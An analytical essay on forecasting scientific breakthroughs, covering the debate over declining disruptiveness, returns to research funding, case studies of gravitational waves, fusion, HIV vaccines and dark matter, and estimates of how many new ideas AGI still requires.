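Crowding probably matters less for ideas that are easy to test. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) accepts the study's argument but makes an exception for new tools that a small laboratory can check for itself, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. New theories have a harder time because their acceptance depends more on what other researchers think.

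AI tools could make crowding worse or better. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, review two recent studies that point in different directions. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by almost 5%. AI may not account for the whole threefold gap, because more productive scientists may be keener to use it. By contrast, AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, drew scientists towards neglected questions. Hill and Stein found that after its release, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, relative to those already mapped.

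### The dispute over disruptiveness

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that science and technology as a whole had become much less disruptive since 1945. They used the CD index, which looks at what later authors cite in the five years after a paper appears. Let F be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. Then

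CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R).

A paper with F = 60, B = 20 and R = 120 scores 40/200, or 0.2. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a high score means people cite the paper instead of its predecessors. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. The average also fell across 3.9 million patents.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced most of this fall to papers with no recorded references. For such a paper B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. A bug in the plotting software left about 970,000 papers with that score out of the 2023 study's histograms, but the averages still included them. Holst and his colleagues checked 100 papers that the SciSciNet database listed as having no references, and 93 of them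 did have some. Missing references are more common in the records of older papers, which makes old science look more disruptive than it was. When Holst and his colleagues adjusted for these records, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, together with a reply. The published title, as the critics' university, VUB, reports it, is milder than the preprint's and says that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the critique, said the work doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking either.

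Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the decline still appears in the critics' own statistical model. Applied to the original data, the model shows disruptiveness falling by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compare this with the 0.091 gap between an average paper, which scores 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that the critics had checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database used for the 2023 study, and the database had the references for 45 of them.

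In the physical sciences, the 2023 study reported that the average score fell from 0.36 to zero, so a fall of 0.082 is less than a quarter as large. The comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for changing citation habits, but it suggests that most of the original decline was not real. Some decline remains, but with over 22 million papers almost any trend is statistically significant, so its size matters more than its significance. A fall of 0.082 seems large in the Nobel comparison mainly because the index barely separates Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones.

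Scientists now publish more papers with longer reference lists, which also distorts the index by raising R and pushing scores towards zero. If R were 720 instead of 120 in the example above, the score would drop from 0.2 to 0.05, even though people were using the paper in the same way. Alexander Petersen and colleagues made this argument in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024). The Economist reported in August 2026 that when they reanalysed the data, disruptiveness seemed if anything to have risen between 2005 and 2015.

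*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline in disruptiveness. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the authors, and many of the studies use the same index or databases, so the findings are far from independent. The most useful studies don't rely on citations. One analysed the wording of US patents and found that by 2010 their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. There are exceptions to the decline, such as AI papers, which became more disruptive after 2014, though another study found that AI patents had become less so.

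Li and colleagues examined 41 million papers and found that the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed about the same. The yearly number matters more to a forecaster than the share. If a field publishes ten breakthroughs among 1,000 papers in one year and ten among 10,000 in a later year, the share has fallen by 90%, but the chance of a breakthrough in a given year hasn't changed.

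### Doubling a budget

One way to compare these findings is to calculate how much each kind of output grows when the input doubles, then take a breakthrough with a hazard rate of 2% a year and multiply that rate by the same factor. This assumes that money affects the chance of a breakthrough in the same way as it affects that output.

| Evidence | Output | Factor per doubling | New hazard rate | Chance within ten years |
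|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azoulay and colleagues, funding of research areas | Private patents | 1.7 | 3.4% | 29% |
| Chu and Evans, small fields | Highly disruptive papers | 1.5 | 3.0% | 26% |
| Chu and Evans, large fields | Highly disruptive papers | 1.2 | 2.4% | 21% |
| Bloom and colleagues, 1970 to mid-2010s | New drugs | 1.2 | 2.4% | 21% |
| Li and colleagues, 1965–2020 | Highly disruptive papers | 1.0 | 2.0% | 18% |

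Without the extra money, the chance within ten years is also 18%. Over 55 years the remaining problems probably got harder, and the growth in research may have kept the number of disruptive papers from falling, so the last row does not show that funding has no effect on breakthroughs. The drug figures have the same bias. Comparisons over decades therefore understate what doubling research spending would achieve next year, while the patent figure probably overstates it, since most patents are incremental.

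A reasonable guess is that doubling a field's research raises the hazard rate of a breakthrough by 20% to 50%, with the higher figure for small fields. This is consistent with the theoretical case for diminishing returns, but the evidence is too limited to rule out that the hazard rate could also double where funders are turning away good and unusual projects.

Doubling a budget also may not double the amount of research done. Trained people are scarce at first, so some of the money goes to higher pay. The US Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then let it fall behind inflation. Universities had already hired more scientists and built more laboratories, and the share of applications that won a grant fell from about 30% to about 20%.

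A smaller, longer-lasting budget increase can achieve at least as much for the same money. If each doubling of the budget raises a 2% annual hazard rate by half, doubling it for five years adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard. Raising it by 20% for 25 years costs the same and adds 0.056. It also avoids layoffs in the sixth year, when the five-year increase would have ended.

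## Four long-funded searches: gravitational waves, fusion, an HIV vaccine and dark matter

We can't determine from averages over thousands of grants whether one long search will succeed, so this section looks at four well-known searches. In each, researchers announced a goal in advance and funders paid for decades of work towards it. Physicists have detected gravitational waves and have gone part of the way to fusion power. Nobody has yet made an effective HIV vaccine or found a particle of dark matter.

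### Gravitational waves

Einstein's theory of gravity implies that colliding stars send out ripples that briefly stretch and squeeze space. Einstein thought these waves were too weak for anyone ever to detect, according to *A Brief History of LIGO*, by Kip Thorne and Rainer Weiss. Thorne and Weiss helped to found LIGO, the American observatory that detected the waves. Its lasers measure two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long, because a passing wave makes one arm very slightly longer than the other.

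By 1972 Weiss had identified all the fundamental sources of noise that his proposed gravitational-wave detector would face, and had shown that it could in principle still detect waves from space. From the late 1970s there was little doubt that the waves existed, because astronomers had observed two neutron stars spiralling together at the rate Einstein's theory predicts.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began paying for gravitational-wave research in the 1970s, according to LIGO (2022). In 1989 the team proposed building detectors from proven technology, which might detect gravitational waves, and later replacing them with advanced ones that very probably would. Congress supplied the first $23 million in 1991. The Hans India's *Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (2016) puts the total cost at $620 million and the upgrade at $200 million. Including research and running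 costs, the NSF spent roughly $1.1 billion over forty years.

Even the best-informed people were bad at predicting when gravitational waves would be detected. In 1981 Thorne bet the astrophysicist Jeremiah Ostriker a case of wine that it would happen by 2000, and he lost. The team was much better at forecasting what each detector could do. The Tech (2025) quotes a warning that the first detectors would detect something only "if nature is really kind".

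There was a calculation behind this caution. A gravitational wave weakens in proportion to the distance it travels, so a detector with half the noise can see twice as far and covers eight times the volume of space:

expected detections per year ∝ (1 / noise)³.

Cutting the noise to a tenth therefore gives a thousand times as many detections. In 2010 the LIGO team and its European partner, Virgo, published estimated yearly rates for mergers of neutron stars, the dense remnants of exploded stars. The table converts these rates into the chance of at least one detection in five years of continuous observation.

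| Estimate | First detectors: events per year | Chance in five years | Advanced detectors: events per year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0002 | 0.1% | 0.4 | 86% |
| Best guess | 0.02 | 10% | 40 | over 99% |
| High | 0.2 | 63% | 400 | over 99% |

The low and high estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, so nobody could have confidently predicted a date. But even at the low rate, the advanced detectors had a 98% chance of success within ten years. The case for sustained funding is rarely this strong, because funders can seldom calculate a hazard rate.

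The first detectors ran between 2002 and 2010 and detected no gravitational waves. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reports that they did pick up logging in Louisiana and earthquakes in Washington state. The team's best guess had been that five years without a detection was about 90% likely, so the failure gave little reason to stop. The NSF had approved the upgrade in 2004, without waiting for a discovery.

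On 14 September 2015, shortly before the upgraded observatory's first official search, both LIGO sites recorded the merger of two black holes. The detectors were still about three times as noisy as their design allowed. Many physicists had expected to detect merging neutron stars first, but that did not happen until 2017. By 2025 LIGO and its partners had recorded about 300 mergers, nearly all of them between black holes.

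LIGO required many inventions, but physicists knew early on which noise those inventions had to remove and roughly how quiet the detector had to be. LIGO's success is therefore better evidence for patience when researchers know the route than when they still lack the key idea.

### Fusion and the plan of 1976

Fusion reactors would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. The fuel has to become a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms, and stay hot and dense long enough to release more energy than the heating uses. The US government has paid for research on holding plasma with magnets since 1951. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, lists $9 billion of spending up to 2000, or $15.8 billion in 2000 prices.

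Most early forecasts gave a date and mentioned money only vaguely. The Energy Research and Development Administration was more careful in its plan of 1976. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five possible programmes, each with its own budget and its own date for a demonstration power plant:

| Programme | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
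|---|---|---|
| Research at a constant level | Possibly never | Not given |
| Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The moderate-growth programme would have cost more than either of the next two because it would have funded staff and laboratories for more years. The dates also depended on results. Even with the aggressive budget, disappointing physics results would have delayed the plant from 1998 to 2005.

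In 1980 Congress passed a law that set 2000 as the target for a demonstration fusion plant, but it never provided the money. The aggressive programme needed $410 million for 1978, and fusion researchers received $325 million. For 1988 it needed $879 million, and they received $190 million in the same prices. Rowberg's figures imply a total of about $4.5 billion from 1978 to 1998, or 29% of what the programme needed.

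The Department of Energy (1985) explained in a new plan that fusion had become less urgent since the energy crisis of the 1970s. In 1996 Congress cut the budget by about a third and told the department to concentrate on the underlying science. The programme then dropped its target date.

### Whether the fusion forecast was wrong

The forecast for 1998 assumed a budget that never came, so the lack of a plant that year doesn't refute it. Stephen Dean, who led the work on the 1976 plan, blames the lack of funding. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004), he argues that physicists would probably have achieved ignition with magnets by 2004 if the government had built a test machine planned for the early 1990s. Ignition means, roughly, that fusion reactions heat the fuel enough to keep themselves going. What happened looks most like the plan's slowest programme, which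 might never have produced a plant.

But some parts of the research were funded and still ran late. Congress paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, a large ring-shaped magnetic machine that was due to start in mid-1981 under the plan but started in December 1982. Officials had hoped it would release as much fusion energy as its heating systems supplied, but its best result, in 1994, was less than a third of that.

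The National Ignition Facility in California is an even clearer test. Its lasers crush a tiny pellet of fuel. It cost about $3.5 billion to build, and its funding was fairly secure because the US nuclear weapons programme uses its data. Dean reported in 2004 that the facility aimed for ignition around 2010, but it achieved ignition in December 2022. The shot released 3.15 megajoules, according to Notebookcheck, from about 2.05 megajoules of laser light.

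So the 1976 forecast was probably too optimistic even for a fully funded programme. If the demonstration plant had been delayed by as long as the laser facility was, it would have opened around 2010. That is still well before any date now proposed, and most of the delay since 1998 may well be due to the budget.

Anyone who uses a conditional forecast also has to estimate whether the condition will hold. If f is the chance that funders pay for the plan, p the chance of success by the date if they do, and q the chance if they don't, then

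chance of success by the date = f × p + (1 − f) × q.

With f = 20%, p = 50% and q = 2%, the chance is about 12%. A policymaker who hears only the 50% will greatly overestimate the chance, even if the scientists who gave that figure were right.

The 1976 plan also could not include later discoveries. In 1982 physicists in Germany found that plasma abruptly starts to hold its heat much better once the heating passes a certain power. Designers of large magnetic reactors have relied on this effect ever since. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that physicists in Lausanne published the first reliable theory of how much power it takes in 2026. A programme that looks like ordinary engineering can thus depend on lucky findings, and researchers can use one for over forty years without fully understanding it.

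### Fusion since ignition

The National Ignition Facility has improved quickly. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs it, reports that in April 2025 the facility produced a record 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light. By May 2026 it had achieved ignition ten times. In April 2026 the government approved more powerful lasers (National Nuclear Security Administration, *NNSA and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Advance Laser Upgrade*, 2026).

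It is still a long way from a power station. The lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, some 35 times as much as the record shot released. A power plant would also have to fire roughly 300,000 times as often as the facility does on its busiest days. Arianna Gleason, a physicist at the SLAC laboratory, told Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* that the facility fires one to three times a day, while a plant would need about ten shots a second.

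Magnetic fusion has not reached break-even. Its best performance came in late 2023, when the Joint European Torus in England produced 69.3 megajoules over six seconds, according to the Belfer Center. ITER, a much larger international machine in France, was due to start up in 2016. Its managers now plan to begin research in 2034 and to use full-power fuel in 2039. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives the US fusion budget as $806 million in 2026, requests $755 million for 2027, and says the United States is reassessing its part in ITER.

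Private companies now put more money into fusion than governments do, at least in the West, and they promise earlier dates. Companies have missed such dates before. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, notes that Helion predicted break-even by 2017 and that TAE promised a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. Manheimer expects all the start-ups to fail and picked his examples to support that view, so they don't show how often companies miss their dates.

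Shutaro Takeda and colleagues made a broader collection in 2023, of 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that estimated when fusion would be ready. They fitted a curve to the estimates for the first electricity:

| Time of forecast | Years until first fusion electricity | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| About 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 |
| About 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 |
| About 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 |
| About 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 |

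The old joke that fusion is always thirty years away was roughly true from 2003 to 2013, but over the next decade the expected date stopped getting later. Researchers may have begun to understand what remained to be done, or the change could reflect the enthusiasm of new companies, one of which Takeda helped to found. The collection gives a passing remark the same weight as a detailed study, and the search for publications wasn't fully systematic.

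*Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) plots another set of past forecasts and is much more sceptical, noting that no fusion reactor is operating after more than half a century. Tammy Ma, who directs fusion energy work at Livermore, thinks success could take "a decade or five". She also says progress will be proportional to funding, which is close to what the planners assumed in 1976.

### An HIV vaccine

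On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus later named HIV. In her statement, forwarded by McGinnis (1984), she said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), an official paper released the same day, said more firmly that a vaccine should be ready for clinical testing within two years. MIT Technology Review recalls that at least one journalist, Judith Randal, doubted this at the time.

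Taken literally, Heckler's forecast was about when vaccine testing would begin, and it was only a little late. Government doctors began testing a candidate vaccine on volunteers in August 1987. The start of a test is easy to forecast, because someone only has to produce something to test. The Spokesman-Review (2024) still calls her "woefully wrong" about the vaccine. The public had heard a forecast of a vaccine that worked, and Heckler herself later remembered it that way. In an interview quoted by National History Day, she says that Robert Gallo, whose laboratory had made the discovery, told her it would take two years, and that nobody yet knew how much trouble the virus's replication would cause.

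HIV turned out to be unusually difficult. It mutates so quickly that one infected person carries a great many variants, and it hides inside the DNA of long-lived cells. Almost nobody clears the infection naturally, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy, as they had for measles or smallpox. Ten large trials have tested whether a vaccine prevents infection:

| Trials | Year of main result | Outcome |
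|---|---|---|
| Two of a protein vaccine, in Thailand and mainly North America | 2003 | No protection |
| Two of a vaccine carried by a cold virus, in the Americas, Australia and South Africa | 2007 | No protection, and possibly a higher risk for some men |
| Combination of two vaccines, in Thailand | 2009 | 31% fewer infections |
| DNA and a cold virus, in the United States | 2013 | No protection |
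| Adapted version of the Thai combination, in South Africa | 2020 | No protection |
| Two based on a mixture of HIV strains, in southern Africa and in Europe and the Americas | 2021 and 2023 | No significant protection |
| Two combinations, in eastern and southern Africa | 2023 | No protection |

The Thai HIV vaccine result of 2009, which seemed to be the long-awaited breakthrough, depended on a difference of only 23 infections, with 51 among vaccinated people and 74 among the others. The South African trial had recorded 129 infections in the vaccinated group and 123 in the placebo group when it stopped in 2020.

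After ten trials without a usable vaccine, Laplace's rule gives an eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of producing one. But several of the ten tested similar designs, so they are closer to six separate attempts, which would make the chance 1 in 8. Neither figure accounts for what researchers have learned. They now know of rare antibodies that block many strains of HIV, and in early trials they have brought people's immune cells through the first steps towards making them. Nobody knows whether a vaccine can bring most people's cells through the remaining steps.

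In most years from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s, governments, charities and companies spent roughly $700 million to $1 billion on the search for an HIV vaccine. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health told the two large research groups it had been supporting, at Duke University and Scripps Research, that it would not renew their funding. No country has licensed an HIV vaccine in the 42 years since Heckler's announcement.

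Drugs have met much of the need instead. From 1996, combinations of drugs turned HIV from a fatal disease into a chronic one for people who could get treatment. Drugs can also prevent infection. In a trial whose results were released in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women given lenacapavir injections twice a year caught HIV. American regulators approved the drug for prevention in 2025.

This success makes a vaccine harder to develop. Ethical rules require researchers to offer volunteers the best available protection, so fewer of them become infected. If the infection rate falls from 3% a year to 0.3%, a trial needs about ten times as many people to record the same number of infections. The drugs also weaken the case for funding such a trial. A forecast that covered only the vaccine would miss the most important result of HIV research, but counting the drugs as a success for the vaccine programme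 would change the goal afterwards.

### Dark matter

Galaxies rotate too fast for the gravity of their visible matter to hold them together. From this and other evidence, most astronomers conclude that the universe contains about five times as much invisible dark matter as ordinary matter. In the 1980s many physicists came to think that dark matter was probably made of a new kind of particle, the WIMP (weakly interacting massive particle). They favoured WIMPs because theories that were already attractive for other reasons predicted such particles, and because the early universe would have produced about the right amount of them to account for dark matter.

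In 1985 Mark Goodman and Edward Witten showed how to look for WIMPs directly. Billions of them should pass through a person every minute, and very occasionally one should strike an atomic nucleus and leave a faint trace. The first search, deep in a South Dakota gold mine, reported its results in 1987. Since then physicists have built ever larger and cleaner detectors, at tens of millions of dollars each. The search never had an official target date, but some cosmologists called the 2010s the decade of the WIMP before the results began to disappoint them.

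Experimenters express sensitivity as a cross-section, the target size that each proton or neutron in a nucleus would present to a passing WIMP. A smaller cross-section means rarer collisions.

| Experiment | Year | Smallest cross-section ruled out, in cm² |
|---|---|---|
| CDMS II | 2004 | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ |
| XENON100 | 2012 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| XENON1T | 2018 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| LZ | 2024 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |

Sensitivity to WIMPs improved by a factor of nearly 200,000 in twenty years, but no experiment has a confirmed detection. Since the late 1990s, the Italian DAMA experiment has reported a yearly rise and fall in its signal, which is what the Earth's motion through a cloud of WIMPs should cause. Two other groups have repeated the search with the same detector material and not found the effect.

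The lack of detections can mean that WIMPs interact more weakly than physicists had hoped, or that dark matter is something else. Suppose that in 2004 a physicist gave WIMPs a 60% chance, and thought their cross-section equally likely to lie in any of the next eight factors of ten. Experiments have since covered about 5.3 of the eight. If WIMPs exist, the chance of having missed them is 2.7/8, or 34%. The probability that dark matter consists of WIMPs then falls from 60% to

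0.6 × 0.34 / (0.6 × 0.34 + 0.4) = 34%.

The chance of success in the next factor of ten has meanwhile risen from 7.5% to about 12%, because fewer places remain where a WIMP could be. The physicist should therefore be much less confident of eventual success but slightly more willing to pay for the next detector, if it costs the same. These figures assume a range of eight factors of ten. With a range of twenty, the chance would have risen only from 3% to 3.6%.

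The searches also face a practical limit, because neutrinos from the sun and the atmosphere leave traces almost identical to those of WIMPs. In 2024 two xenon detectors saw the first hints of such traces from solar neutrinos. Once detectors are roughly ten times more sensitive, this background will make further progress much slower and more expensive. If dark matter consists of much lighter particles called axions, physicists need different equipment, which several groups are already using. If it interacts only through gravity, no detector of this kind will find it.

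### Comparing the four

| Search | Known target | Signs of progress | Solvability | Steadiness of funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational waves | Yes, with a calculated signal and the sensitivity needed | Noise fell towards a known level | Very high | Mostly steady after 1991 |
| Fusion power | Yes, with several competing designs | Energy output rose by many orders of magnitude | High for the physics, uncertain for affordable electricity | Poor for magnetic fusion, good for the laser facility |
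| HIV vaccine | Partly, since nobody knows how to produce the immune response needed | One weak success that later failed to repeat | Uncertain | Good until 2025 |
| Dark matter particles | No, only a list of candidates | Sensitivity rose greatly, but towards an unknown level | Uncertain, and lower after each failure | Fairly good |

Steady funding doesn't explain why the search for gravitational waves succeeded and the other three haven't. HIV vaccine researchers had more dependable support than American magnetic fusion researchers but have made less progress. Knowing in advance what success requires seems to matter more. LIGO and the dark matter experiments both became thousands of times more sensitive, but only LIGO's physicists could calculate how much sensitivity they needed.

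However, these ratings benefit from hindsight. Gravitational-wave detection looks very solvable now because it worked, but in the early 1990s several prominent astronomers opposed LIGO as an expensive gamble. If the signal from the first merger had arrived ten years later, people might now cite LIGO as an example of overconfident theory.

The four cases also can't provide a reliable success rate. If we count only gravitational waves as a success, the rate is one in four, but with so few cases a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. The sample also isn't random, because all four searches are famous and lasted for decades, which required at least some promise or a powerful sponsor. A fair sample would include searches that funders abandoned after five years and that hardly anyone remembers. Omitting them creates the same survivorship bias that affects lists of old conjectures.

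We also can't rerun any of these searches with a different budget, so nobody knows whether fusion would have worked by 2010 with the full $15.5 billion, or whether physicists elsewhere would have found gravitational waves without the NSF. In all four cases, people could say quite precisely what they were looking for. Searches for an idea that nobody can describe seldom have their own budget, so they rarely appear in histories like these.

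## How many new ideas AI still needs

AI researchers disagree about how many new ideas AGI still requires. Some think today's methods will produce it with more computing power and better engineering. Others expect to need one or two more breakthroughs, or a new paradigm. The number of missing ideas strongly affects when AGI will arrive, because each one has its own waiting time.

### From no missing ideas to a new paradigm

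Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, comes close to saying that nothing is missing. In late 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz he wished everybody could agree that we had already passed AGI. In Kantrowitz's (2026) interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis rejected this and said AGI shouldn't become "a marketing term for commercial gain".

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, emphasises a loop in which models write code and do AI research, which produces better models sooner. If he is right, people may not need to come up with the missing ideas themselves. Stellar Moments, which summarises Amodei's Davos panel with Hassabis, reports that Hassabis could see the loop working in coding and mathematics but was unsure it would get past every bottleneck. Hassabis also thinks AGI should include robots, which take time to build and test.

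Hassabis has given the most detailed version of the middle position. He told Kantrowitz in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", in areas such as continual learning, better memory, and long-term reasoning and planning. He was sure that large models like today's would be a key component of AGI, but didn't know whether they would be all of it. By April, according to the newsletter The AI Corner, he gave even odds that closing the remaining gaps would require new ideas. But in Y Combinator's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he still called continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory unsolved, and expected AGI to require all of them.

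Demis Hassabis has changed his forecast date for AGI more than his list of what AI still needs. In a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June, he expected AGI around 2030. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports his October forecast that AGI could arrive as early as 2028, and adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome.

| 2026 | What Hassabis thought was missing | When he expected AGI |
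|---|---|---|
| January | Probably one or two big breakthroughs | In five to ten years |
| April | One or two things at most, perhaps needing no new idea | About 2030 |
| June | "Extra things" that the leading labs were working on | 2030, give or take a year |
| October | Several technical limits | 2028 or 2029 |

Over nine months, his forecast moved earlier by three to seven years. People outside the company can't tell whether he now expects the missing pieces sooner or has come to think that scaling will supply them.

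Researchers who want a different paradigm disagree about what it should be. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, left Meta to start a company that builds systems with an internal model of the physical world. According to *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks it will combine lessons from deep learning with something else. Marcus has long favoured explicit rules and symbols. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued in 2025 that LLMs are a dead end because they copy what people wrote instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

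Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks the human cortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. In his view, LLMs get nearly all their power from imitating human text, so they are naturally limited by existing human knowledge. The mathematics of 2026 counts against a strict version of that claim, since no human had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for them to imitate. But mathematics is unusually easy to learn by trial and error, because a program can check the answers. Byrnes's own test is much messier, since he wants to see an AI found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help.

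Part of this disagreement is about how to count new ideas. Hassabis points out that DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, already combined neural networks with an older search method. If somebody combined an LLM with a new way of learning, Hassabis could call that one missing idea and LeCun could call it a new paradigm.

### Six unsolved problems

Another way to count is to list what current systems can't do. One such list, from a sceptic who doubts AGI will arrive soon, has six problems: continual learning, data efficiency, generalisation, hierarchical planning, reliability and learning from video. Some of the evidence sceptics gave for these problems in 2025 is already out of date.

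Continual learning is the clearest remaining gap. An employee gets better at a job over a year, whereas an LLM stops learning when its training ends. Developers compensate for this by giving the model notes from earlier sessions and releasing retrained versions every few months. Hassabis wants learning that changes the model itself as people use it, and he said in January that nobody had solved this. DeepMind's AlphaZero kept improving on what it already knew, but only at board games, which are much simpler than the real world.

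People also learn from far less data than LLMs do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments, roughly a hundred thousand times as much. Once trained, though, an LLM can often learn a new word or rule from a single example, and the best systems no longer need a thousand photographs to recognise a banana. AGI may not need to match human efficiency in training. A system that reads millions of papers cheaply can make up for inefficient learning with more data, except in work where the examples don't exist.

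Generalisation means coping with things unlike the training data. In 2025 sceptics pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve, because the best AI systems scored under 30% on it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% in February 2026. Sceptics also described LLMs as search tools for mathematicians, which was fair at the time but is now plainly wrong. Hassabis sets a higher standard, which is inventing a theory like general relativity. In January he thought AI was nowhere near that, however many Erdős problems it solved. The famous proofs since then have answered questions that people posed, so they don't show whether AI can meet his standard.

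Hierarchical planning is the ability to break a task into smaller tasks, and those into still smaller ones. Making a sandwich includes getting the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Hassabis said in January that AI systems could plan over short periods but not over years, the way a student does when taking a degree to get a better job later. This gap has been narrowing steadily. METR's record for software tasks roughly doubled in spring 2026, and Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis lasted six weeks, although he directed it. Long-term planning may need many small improvements rather than a single breakthrough.

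The same could be true of reliability. If a job has fifty steps and an AI gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%. Real systems do somewhat better because they can notice and fix mistakes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if LLMs disappointed economically, he would blame unreliability. He compared them to self-driving cars that seem able to do everything but still have a long way to go. Waymo's driverless taxis now have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's published data, but Waymo chooses where they drive and has remote staff to help them.

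The last problem is learning from video. Text is made of words, so a model can assign a probability to each possible next word, but nobody can usefully list every possible next frame of a video. Sceptics concluded that models couldn't learn from video. Hassabis disagrees. He argues that DeepMind's video generator, Veo, must have some grasp of how liquids and objects behave, because it can produce ten or twenty seconds of a realistic scene. He admits that its physics isn't fully accurate. Researchers still have to turn such a model into one that a robot can use for planning.

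Researchers seem to have made no progress on the core of one of the six problems, while existing methods have partly solved the other five. The problems don't each need a separate idea, since a good method for continual learning might also improve memory and data efficiency. But a single named problem can require several new ideas.

Researchers can also expect to need a new idea and then find that they don't. Hassabis said at Stanford that the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years had been how well transformers learned language from the internet alone, without acting in the world through robots or simulations. He also recalled most people thinking it would take at least 10 or 20 years to get enough data and the right algorithms to predict the shapes of proteins. DeepMind started on the problem in 2016 and had largely solved it by 2020.

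### How the number of ideas changes the date

Suppose each missing idea has a constant hazard rate and takes eight years to arrive on average. Eight years is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. The chance that a given idea arrives within t years is then 1 − e^(−t/8), which reaches 50% after 8 × ln 2, or about 5.5 years.

If AI needs n ideas and separate groups look for them at the same time,

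chance that all n have arrived by year t = (1 − e^(−t/8))^n.

With three ideas this reaches 50% after about 13 years, because AGI has to wait for the slowest of the three. The wait is longer still if nobody can start looking for the second idea until the first is known. The waits then add up, and with x = t/8,

chance that all n have arrived by year t = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(n−1)/(n−1)!).

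For three ideas in sequence, the median is about 21 years.

| Missing ideas | Median wait, in parallel | Median wait, in sequence | Chance within ten years, in parallel | Chance within ten years, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 years | 5.5 years | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 9.8 years | 13.4 years | 51% | 36% |
| 3 | 12.6 years | 21.4 years | 36% | 13% |
| 6 | 17.7 years | 45.4 years | 13% | 0.2% |

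Six ideas that can be worked on in parallel have a shorter median wait than three that must come in sequence, so whether ideas depend on earlier ones can matter more than how many are needed. AI probably needs ideas of both kinds. Researchers can work on memory and video at the same time, but Hassabis thinks planning over years in the real world will need good world models first.

In April, Hassabis gave even odds that no new idea is needed. If one is needed otherwise, then on these figures the chance of having everything in hand within three years is 0.5 + 0.5 × 31%, or 66%. If two ideas are certainly needed, the chance is only 10% even if they are worked on in parallel, and it would reach 50% only if each took 2.4 years on average. The date he gave in October therefore fits his April odds much better than the "one or two" breakthroughs he mentioned in January.

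Nobody knows how many ideas are missing, and this widens the forecast in both directions. Take a forecaster who is sure that AI needs exactly three more ideas in sequence, and another who thinks one, three and five equally likely. Both expect three ideas on average, and so an average wait of 24 years. But the variance of the wait, which measures its spread, has two parts:

variance = 8² × (average number of ideas) + 8² × (variance of the number of ideas).

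The second part is zero for the first forecaster. For the other it is about 171, on top of 192 from the first part.

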